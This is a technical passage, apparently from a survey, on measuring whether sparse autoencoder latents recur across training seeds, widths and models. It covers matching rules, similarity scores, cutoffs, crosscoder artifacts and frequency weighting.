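The choice of cutoff could also change which SAE design scored higher. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The designs included ReLU and BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the 50-million-token BatchTopK SAE shared more latents with its reference than the ReLU SAE did at a cutoff of 0.5 (49% against 41%), but fewer at 0.7 (18% against 30%). On Pythia-160M, the ReLU SAE led at both cutoffs.

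However, this comparison may reveal little about the effect of the seed. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs of latents from two of their ReLU SAEs, and in two pairs both latents have the same index, such as 2782 with 2782. Each SAE has thousands of latents, so this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, a latent that died early in both would match almost perfectly between them, which might be why the ReLU SAEs do well at the stricter cutoff.

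The easiest way to settle the conflict would be to rescore Song and colleagues' trained SAEs with Paulo and Belrose's rule, both with and without dead latents. If the ReLU SAEs scored higher, the disagreement would be about measurement. If the TopK SAEs still scored higher, someone would need to train both designs on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 with several seeds, matching them on layer, width, tokens, sparsity and reconstruction.

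### Ninety-six seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues came close to running this second comparison, though only on GPT-2. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. They trained each one on a billion tokens from the residual stream at layer 7, in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. Instead of asking whether a latent matches in one other run, they estimated its reappearance probability:

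$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

The probability for latent $i$ is the share of the other 95 runs that contain at least one decoder direction with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it. Several latents may share a partner, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same result. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, so an unstable latent reappears in no more than four of the 95 runs.

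Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75, so under this matching rule one would expect a single new seed to reproduce about 75% of the latents. That is far above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the model, activations, width and matching rule all differ.

They then compared SAE designs at the same layer and width. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

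| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
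| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, 81% of the ReLU latents are stable, compared with 52% for TopK, which supports Paulo and Belrose's ranking. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off, because the ReLU SAEs reconstruct the activations less well, but worse reconstruction does not fully explain the difference in stability. The second ReLU SAE explains almost the same variance as the first TopK SAE and still has far fewer unstable latents. Similarly, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs with the same explained variance (0.902) have 3.8% and 11.8% unstable latents, respectively. Gerasimov and colleagues also used an extra loss term to revive dead latents, which fits the suspicion that dead latents hurt the ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues'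 study.

The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking, because a second table in the same paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for TopK SAEs at what appears to be the same layer, width and sparsity.

More training does not remove the problem. As the number of training tokens rose from 10 million to 10 billion, the unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

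Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cutoffs, the stable share fell sharply and left most latents unstable, even though many of them had high explanation scores. Reappearance across seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which explanation scores could not do. The stable share may have fallen because latents on random networks mostly respond to one token or a handful, as Heap and colleagues found. GPT-2 has about 50,000 distinct tokens and these dictionaries have 16,384 latents, so each seed may cover a different selection of tokens.

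### Which latents fail to reappear

Unstable latents tend to be rare and superficial. In the main experiment, they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" occurred in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tro" or "wr", and typical stable ones to the phrase "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns.

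The unstable latents also had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents, and then sets of unstable latents four times as large to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

Song and colleagues found a similar pattern on Pythia-160M. The latents that fired least often had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, and those that fired most often had 0.96. A study that drops rare latents before matching, or weights latents by how often they fire, will therefore report a higher shared fraction. Either choice is defensible, but the result then describes the common latents rather than the whole dictionary.

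### How seeds can share a subspace but not its directions

Although unstable latents rarely reappear individually, Gerasimov and colleagues found that as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space under every seed. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE accounted for much of the unstable latents in another. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one SAE worked nearly as well on the others. The unstable latents covered fewer effective dimensions (about 59–65% of the number of neurons) than an equally large set of stable ones (80–81%).

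Rotation can have this effect on dictionaries, as it did on the neurons of the rotated layer described earlier. Suppose that in a three-dimensional subspace of the activation space, one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span this subspace, but every cosine between them is either 0.67 or −0.33, so at a cutoff of 0.7 the SAEs share no latents there.

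Sparsity normally prevents this. If features point in well-separated directions and only a few are present at a time, the true directions reconstruct each activation with fewer latents than a rotated set would. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which sparsity identifies the true directions for some features but not for others. Each activation had 32 entries and was the sum of eight features drawn from 100. Eighty of the features pointed in directions spread over all 32 dimensions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane.

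TopK SAEs recovered the 80 spread-out features almost perfectly under every seed, but the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Any point in a plane can be written as a weighted sum of two suitable directions, and many different pairs work. When several of the 20 features are present together, a pair of learned latents can replace all of them, so training does little to favor the true directions. The SAE must still reconstruct activity within the plane, so the learned subspaces were more similar across seeds than chance would produce.

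However, rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. If each SAE had just four latents spread evenly around the plane, every direction in it would be within 45 degrees of one of them (a cosine of at least 0.71) and would count as a match. A reappearance probability of 0.25 suggests that the SAEs placed very few latents in the plane or mixed in other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have found one mechanism that can produce unstable latents, but have not shown that it produces all the unstable latents in real models.

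A low fraction of shared SAE latents is weak evidence that two models represent different things, because their SAEs may have divided the same subspace differently. A study that finds few matching latents should also compare the subspaces before concluding that the models differ.

Pooling runs is another way to reduce the effect of the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly tuned the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. Such a dictionary would suit a study of universality if the researcher discloses that the procedure has already selected for reproducible latents.

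### Width and training length

No width is clearly right. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes and sorts the latents of the larger one into those that resemble latents in the smaller dictionary and those that capture something it missed. The paper calls the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommends trying several widths to see which suits the task.

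The effect of width on consistency also varies. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs overlapped less on Pythia-160M, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that consistency rose with width in some cases and fell in others. The table shows the percentage of unstable latents in their TopK SAEs.

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
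| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

In Pythia-160M, making the dictionary four times wider cut the share of unstable features by almost two thirds at layer 4 but increased it more than sevenfold at layer 7, so no general correction for width would work for both layers. Researchers comparing two models would have to repeat the comparison at several widths and measure the consistency between seeds at each width.

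Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data suggest why extra width can reduce agreement between seeds. With 160 latents and only 80 true features, their SAEs recovered the features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but dictionaries from different seeds scored only 0.77 against each other. Several latents represented each feature about equally well, and the choice among them varied with the seed. Too little width also reduces agreement. With 80 latents and 800 features, the SAEs could not represent every feature, so recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.

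Unequal widths also limit one-to-one matching, which can pair at most as many latents as the smaller dictionary has. If one model's dictionary has 16,384 latents and the other's has 65,536, at most 25% of the larger dictionary's latents can match, even if the models have identical features.

An SAE can reconstruct well before it has trained long enough for such comparisons. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B reconstructed nearly as well as the reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million tokens, with a small fraction of the data. But the share of their latents that matched the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. If these SAEs started from the same weights, the figures for independent seeds might be even lower. Two SAEs that reconstruct well could therefore share few latents simply because training stopped early.

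### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder does this for two models, usually a base model and a version fine-tuned for chat. It reads both models' activations and computes a single activity $f_j$ for each latent $j$, but gives the latent a separate decoder direction in each model. The lengths of these directions indicate which model uses the latent:

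$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent about equally, and a value near 1 suggests that only the chat model uses it. Because both models have the same $f_j$, a crosscoder cannot show that they respond to different inputs. It assumes a common activation pattern, which researchers studying universality would want to test.

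Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the usual sparsity penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. For each latent, the penalty adds $f_j\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$ to the loss, which causes two errors.

In the first case, the penalty shrinks the decoder direction to zero for the model in which the feature is weaker. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length $s$ to a model's activation, the latent's activity is 1, and its decoder direction has length $n$. The loss is $(s-n)^2 + \alpha n$, which is smallest at $n = s - \alpha/2$, or at 0 if that is negative. With $\alpha = 1$, a feature with length 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model gets decoder directions of length 0.5 and 0. The correct $\Delta_j$ is 0.75,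 but the crosscoder gives 1, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

In the second, the crosscoder represents one shared feature with two latents. A single shared latent with activity $f$ and directions of length 1 adds $f(1 + 1) = 2f$ to the penalty. One latent for the base model and another for the chat model add $f + f$, which is the same, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

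Minder and colleagues tested for both errors on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only direction could help reconstruct the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in a crosscoder with the L1 penalty failed the test, while most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of a direction, and two separate latents take up two places among the active latents instead of the one that a shared latent takes.

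To test whether the chat-only latents affected behaviour, they added the chat model's contributions from selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected latents with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's early predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, latents with a high $\Delta_j$ did no better than the rest. A researcher who relied on the L1 crosscoder would have overstated how many new features chat training creates.

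The L1 penalty makes models look more different than they are, and joint training can have the opposite effect. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. About half the time, training selects the active latents jointly across the four models, and otherwise it applies one randomly chosen model's selection to all of them. The loss is also lower when each model's latents reconstruct the other models' activations well.

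SharedSAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs, which is good evidence that one dictionary can describe all four models. The correlation between models' latent activations was 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards, but this result is harder to interpret because training rewards such agreement. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that joint selection makes latents fire together by construction, so they also selected latents separately for each model. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint selection but lower ones under separate selection. Even with separate selection, the encoders had been trained to produce similar activations across models. Training the same system on models with random weights would show how much agreement the method can produce without any learned features.

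Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used small adapters to connect five language models to a common space, and trained one SAE dictionary there for all of them. They could almost always match a text's representation from one model to the same text among 3,600 representations from another. But their loss explicitly pulls representations of the same text together. They had also kept only models whose activations a linear map could align with Llama-3.2-3B's well enough to find the right text among 4,096 more than half the time. Models that passed this screen scored at least 90% and those that failed scored at most 5%, so the exact threshold made no difference. The screen suits their purpose of reusing tools across compatible models, but a claim that language models in general share a space would need to count the models that failed.

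## Deciding when two latents count as the same feature

To calculate a shared fraction, a researcher must choose a similarity score for latents, a rule for pairing them, a cutoff, and which latents to include. The choice of score alone can greatly change the result. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, tested two scores on the same small dictionaries with a cutoff of 0.7. They got a shared fraction of 1.1% when they compared decoder directions and about 30% when they compared activations.

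### Three kinds of similarity

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the model's activation for an input. On that input, latent $j$ has activity $a_j$, and its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ has length 1. Suvorikova and colleagues define three similarities between latent $j$ in one SAE and latent $k$ in another:

| Similarity | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | What the latents add to the reconstruction | $\mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_k$ |
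| Activation | How strongly they are active on each input | $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_k] \,/ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[a_k^2]}$ |
| Causal | How the model's output changes without them | $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{e}_k] \,/ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_k\rVert^2}$ |

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the change in the output when the researcher subtracts $a_j\mathbf{d}_j$ from the activation. All three scores are cosines, so identical latents score 1.

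Activation similarity is like the Pearson correlation that many studies use, except that it does not subtract each latent's average activation. This matters for latents that are often active. If two independent latents are each active at constant strength on a quarter of tokens, their Pearson correlation is 0 but their activation similarity is 0.25. In the small dictionaries above, where 16 of the 64 latents are active on each token, one-to-one pairs averaged 0.57 in activation similarity and 0.48 in Pearson correlation.

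Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even if the SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Suppose the activation is always $z\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{g}$ is a fixed direction and the strength $z$ varies between inputs. One latent is active when $z$ is at most 2 and another when $z$ is above 2, and both have the decoder direction $\mathbf{g}$. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0.

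The reverse is just as easy to construct. Let the activation be $z(\mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2)$, with $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ orthogonal. If two latents have decoder directions $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$, and both always have activity $z$, their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder similarity is 0.

These examples prove that the scores can disagree, but not that they often do. An ordinary ReLU latent could not produce the pair that splits the range of $z$, because its activity can only rise or only fall as $z$ grows, and the example needs one that rises until $z = 2$ and then drops to zero. In trained SAEs the scores tend to agree more. Paulo and Belrose found that the encoder cosines of matched latents, which partly reflect when the latents are active, correlated strongly with their decoder cosines.

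Causal similarity depends on both of the others. If the rest of the network were a fixed linear map $J$, it would be

$$\text{causal} = \text{activation} \times \cos(J\mathbf{d}_j, J\mathbf{d}_k)$$

Causal similarity could then never exceed activation similarity, because latents that are active on different inputs cannot have the same effects. Decoder similarity sets no such limit, and latents with similar decoder directions can have opposite effects. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if later layers use only the second entry, removing the two latents pushes the output in opposite directions. Real networks are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best when the removed contributions are small.

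### Scores that work across models

Decoder similarity only makes sense if both SAEs describe the same activation space, normally the same location in the same model. The 200th entry of an activation in Pythia has no relation to the 200th entry in Mamba. The mistake is easy to miss with two training runs of one architecture, because the activations have the same length and the calculation runs without an error. The cosines would probably be close to zero even if both networks had learned the same features. A researcher can first fit a map from one space to the other, but the choice of map is then another decision in the analysis.

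Activation similarity only requires both models to process the same inputs, which is why Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues matched latents by how their activations correlate. If the models divide text into tokens differently, researchers also need a rule for aligning the tokens. Causal similarity requires comparable outputs. Two language models with the same vocabulary both assign a score to every possible next token, so a researcher can compare how those scores change, but two image encoders may produce vectors that can't be compared this way.

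A study that compares latents across models needs a same-model baseline computed with the same score. Paulo and Belrose's 42% figure for two seeds comes from encoder and decoder cosine similarities, so it cannot be the baseline for a cross-model result based on activations. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using activation correlations for all their comparisons, including the one between SAEs on the same model.

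### One-to-one or nearest neighbour

Once every pair of latents has a similarity score, the simplest rule matches each latent to the most similar one in the other dictionary, which allows several latents to share a match. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches latents one-to-one to maximise total similarity.

Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.5 to B2, while A2 has 0.8 to B1 and 0.2 to B2. Under nearest-neighbour matching, A1 and A2 both match B1, and at a cutoff of 0.7 both count as shared. One-to-one matching that maximises total similarity pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 is greater than 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. Only A2 then counts as shared, because A1 is no longer matched to B1, even though they are the most similar pair.

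Such conflicts are uncommon in the tests so far. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same shared fraction with either rule, because the Hungarian algorithm gave most latents their nearest neighbour. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the latents matched under at least one rule were matched under both. In Suvorikova and colleagues' small dictionaries, the average decoder cosine was 0.41 with one-to-one matching and 0.44 with nearest neighbours. The gap was wider for activation similarity, at 0.57 against 0.62.

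All of these tests compare SAEs of equal width on one model. The rule probably matters more when the widths differ, or when the latents come from different models and good partners are scarcer. Removing shared partners considerably changed one of Lan and colleagues' cross-model scores.

### Splitting and absorption

Neither rule works well when the two dictionaries divide a feature differently. In splitting, one dictionary has a single general latent and the other has several specific ones that together cover the same inputs. If a specific latent accounts for a share $m$ of the general latent's energy (its average squared activity), the activation similarity between the two is $\sqrt{m}$.

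One SAE might have a single apostrophe latent while another has separate latents for "let's", "I'll" and "don't", which account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the single latent's energy. Their similarities to the single latent would be 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. At a cutoff of 0.7, only the "let's" latent would match and the other two would count as unshared, although the three together do exactly the same job as the single latent. If the energy were split evenly, all three similarities would be 0.58 and none would match.

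Absorption occurs when a general latent stops activating on some of its inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its role there. Paulo and Belrose mention a latent for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" if the dictionary also has a latent for that word. The "lion" latent then adds both contributions, so its decoder direction tilts towards that of the general latent. If the two contributions are equally strong and orthogonal, the tilted direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that of a pure "lion" latent, even though both latents activate on exactly the same tokens. If "lion" accounted for 20% of the general latent's energy, the general latent without "lion" would still have an activation similarity of 0.89 with the original.

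Optimal transport handles both cases by letting one latent have several partial counterparts. In Suvorikova and colleagues' version, it takes four steps:

1. Give each latent a mass equal to its share of the dictionary's total energy.
2. Set the cost of moving mass from latent $j$ to latent $k$ at $2(1 - \text{activation similarity})$.
3. Find the cheapest way to move all the mass of one dictionary onto the other, with a penalty $\varepsilon$ that favours spreading it out.
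4. Report the total cost, and the fraction of each latent's mass that went to each counterpart.

In the apostrophe example, 50%, 30% and 20% of the general latent's mass would go to the three specific ones. With absorption and almost no penalty, the fraction that moves to the specific latent equals the fraction of energy it absorbed. These results hold when the latents have no others to match with, but in a full dictionary all latents compete for the same mass.

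The fractions also depend on which dictionary the researcher starts from. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs on a very small story-writing model, and two of these SAEs each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's mass went to the other, but this was only 54.76% of the mass that the other latent received. A researcher could call the pair a near-perfect match or a partial one, depending on which fraction they used.

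Researchers also choose the penalty $\varepsilon$. A good way to test a value is to compare a dictionary with itself, since each latent should keep all its mass. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, latents kept 73–81% of their mass in GPT-2 and in a larger story model, but only 28–29% in Pythia-160M, so mass that spreads over several latents in Pythia at this setting is not evidence of splitting.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use the same mathematics to compare individual latents. They represent each latent by the 500 model activations on which it is most active, calculate the transport cost between two latents' sets, and match each latent to the one with the lowest cost. The similarity score draws on more information, but each latent is still matched to only one other.

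Wider dictionaries might undo some of the splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs of increasing size should recover a growing list of the most common features in the data, provided the sparsity is suitable. A general latent that disappears as a dictionary grows should then return as it grows further. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. For prefixes, places and species, both general and specific features were easiest to recover at one of the two largest widths, and in some cases recovery of a general feature fell and then rose again. In SAEs with around 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes. If the same holds inside language models, researchers comparing two models at an intermediate width could conclude that the models do not share a general feature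 when wider dictionaries would find it in both.

### What a cutoff of 0.7 means

A cutoff should at least exclude matches that would arise by chance. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The highest of $F$ such cosines is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln F}$ standard deviations above the average, so the best match for a latent among $F$ random directions is about

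$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

With 16,384 latents and 768 dimensions this is 0.16, which is a slight overestimate. Quadrupling the number of latents only raises it to 0.17. The number of dimensions matters much more. For 64 latents in 64 dimensions the formula gives 0.36, so the average of 0.44 in Suvorikova and colleagues' small dictionaries is less impressive than it looks.

In larger models, almost any pair of matched latents is more similar than chance would predict. Song and colleagues took 20 matched pairs from Pythia-160M in each range of decoder cosines. They had a language model explain both latents in each pair and rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations were in meaning.

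| Cutoff | Shared fraction | Average rating of the pairs that this cutoff adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 83% | 8.28 |
| 0.34 | 92% | 4.12 |
| 0.19 | 98% | 3.27 |
| 0.11 | 99.8% | 2.19 |

Beating chance is much too weak a standard for calling two latents the same feature. A researcher who used it could report that the dictionaries share 98% of their latents, including pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58. Those pairs are at least twice as similar as expected by chance, but their explanations mostly describe different things.

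The usual cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.7, comes from convention and from the shape of one distribution. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Paulo and Belrose plotted the cosine similarities of matched latents and found two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. When a wide gap separates the clusters, any cutoff within it gives about the same answer. Some comparisons have no such gap. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs, nearly a third of the latents counted as shared at a cutoff of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

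A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so if latent X matches Y at 0.7 and Y matches Z at 0.7, X and Z can be at right angles. A researcher who follows a feature through several seeds, layers or models one match at a time could therefore end up with an unrelated latent, even though every match passed the cutoff.

Plotting the shared fraction against the cutoff takes little work and gives much more information than reporting it at a single cutoff. Suppose two pairs of dictionaries both have a shared fraction of 60% at a cutoff of 0.7. In the first pair, all the matches have cosines above 0.95, and in the second they all lie between 0.7 and 0.9. At a cutoff of 0.9, the shared fraction would still be 60% for the first pair but would fall to 0% for the second.

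Gerasimov and colleagues did such a sweep for their SAE designs on GPT-2. As the cutoff rose, the share of latents that reappeared in nearly every seed fell for every design, but the order of the designs stayed the same. The ranking of the designs is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, however, the choice of cutoff reversed a ranking. Peng and colleagues varied the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 for both decoder cosines and activation correlations.

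### When a latent counts as active

Some studies compare only the sets of inputs on which latents are active and ignore how strongly they are active. Peng and colleagues' theory uses the F1 score, which is twice the number of inputs on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which the first is active plus the number on which the second is active. Computing this score requires a threshold above which a latent counts as active, and the theory allows any threshold that gives a match. In a robustness check, they counted a latent as active when its activity exceeded the SAE's median positive activity.

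The threshold can decide the outcome. Suppose two latents are active on the same four apostrophes with strength 5. Each also responds with strength 0.5 to six other tokens, with no overlap between the two sets of six. If any positive activity counts, each latent is active on ten tokens and they share four, so F1 is 8/20 = 0.4. With a threshold of 1, only the apostrophes remain and F1 is 1. The activation similarity from the table of formulas is 0.99, because squaring makes the weak responses almost irrelevant. A researcher who thinks weak activity is mostly noise would prefer the higher figures, while one who wants to know whether the latents respond to anything besides apostrophes would prefer 0.4.

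### Which latents count, and how much

Researchers often exclude latents that are rarely active, because a similarity score based on a few tokens is unreliable. The same cutoff can be stricter for one model than for another. Cao and colleagues required at least 30 activations, but counted them over 1.28 million tokens for Gemma-2-2B and 128,000 for GPT-2, so a latent in GPT-2 had to be active ten times as often to qualify.

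Filtering or weighting latents by frequency would change Song and colleagues' results modestly. The averages they list for latents of different frequencies imply an overall mean cosine of 0.83. Dropping the latents active on fewer than 54 tokens per million, about a sixth of the dictionary, would raise this to 0.85, and weighting each latent by how often it is active would raise it to about 0.9. However, this was a TopK dictionary with few dead latents, and a filter would have a larger effect in one with many. Frequency is also an imperfect guide to which latents will match, since Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched latents that were active more often than the shared ones.

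Weighting also matters for cross-model results. When Ognev and colleagues selected latents separately for each of their four language models, 86% of the latents in their joint dictionary had activation correlations above 0.5 between models. Weighting each latent by how often the models used it raised this share to 96%. A researcher needs the unweighted share to catalogue shared features and the weighted share to measure how much of the models' ordinary activity the shared latents cover.

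The energy weighting used in the optimal transport comparison above goes further in the same direction. In Suvorikova and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, 6 to 11 latents out of thousands held half of the energy. In the larger models they tested, such latents were active in most documents, often on punctuation and function words. An energy-weighted score therefore mostly measures how well a handful of very common latents match. These latents also matched comparatively well. Across three models with two widths each, the latents holding the top 50% of the energy accounted for 16–29% of the total transport cost, while those holding the bottom 10% accounted for 28–40%.

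Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, weight latents in the opposite way. They use a single SAE to find corresponding items in different systems, such as the same theorem in two proof languages. Each item gets a list of average latent activities, and the cosine between two lists measures how alike the items are. Before taking the cosine, they multiply each latent's activity by

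$$\log\frac{N}{1 + n}$$

where $N$ is the number of items and $n$ is the number on which the latent is active. With 1,000 items, a latent that is active on 999 of them gets a weight of 0 and one that is active on nine gets 4.6.

This weighting reduced the contribution of latents active on more than 1% of ordinary text from 56–91% of the cosine, depending on the task, to 0–6%. Without it, one latent for mathematical or programming notation, active on 99% of tokens, was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the matches. The weighting also made the matches much better. In the task of finding a theorem's counterpart in another proof language, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank rose from 0.095 to 0.661 for the hardest pair of languages.

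This study compared texts within one dictionary and did not match latents between dictionaries, but its result also applies to comparisons of two models' activity over a common set of latents. A high unweighted cosine could come almost entirely from latents that are active on nearly every input. Energy weighting and rarity weighting are both reasonable, but researchers who use only one have decided in advance whether common or rare features matter more.

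### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Similar directions and similar activity are indirect evidence that two latents do the same thing. One can test this by removing each latent in turn and comparing the results. Li (2026) did this for two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every latent with its one-to-one match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

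Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_j$ be the change in the encoder's output on an image when latent $j$ is absent, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_k$ the change when its match is absent. The error of the pair, summed over 500 new images, is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}_k - \boldsymbol{\delta}_j \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta}_j \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size would barely pass.

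| Setting | Encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 | Pass the output test | Pass with the matches in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 79% | 70% | 58% |

In these settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so the usual cutoff wrongly excluded none. But it let in many pairs with different effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs above the cutoff failed. The pass rates are still well above chance, since Li shuffled the matches to form 4,608 pairs and none of them passed.

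The tolerance of 0.25 is itself a cutoff, and changing it altered the share of pairs that passed but not the order of the three settings. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 7.5% of pairs passed with a tolerance of 0.1 and 16.3% with a tolerance of 0.5. At layer 11 with the smaller dictionary, the shares were 61.1% and 74.9%. Li chose 0.25 before running the main comparisons and labels the analyses added afterwards, including those with the other two tolerances, so readers can tell which results could not have influenced the choice.

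A cheaper calculation predicts most of these outcomes. Li compared what the two latents add to the activation at the layer where the SAEs operate, without running the rest of the network. The error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity and $r$ is the size of the match's activity relative to the original's. Even with the most favourable $r$, this cannot fall below $1 - c^2\rho^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51 at this layer, even if the latents are active on exactly the same inputs. Getting down to 0.25 takes a product $c\rho$ of at least 0.87.

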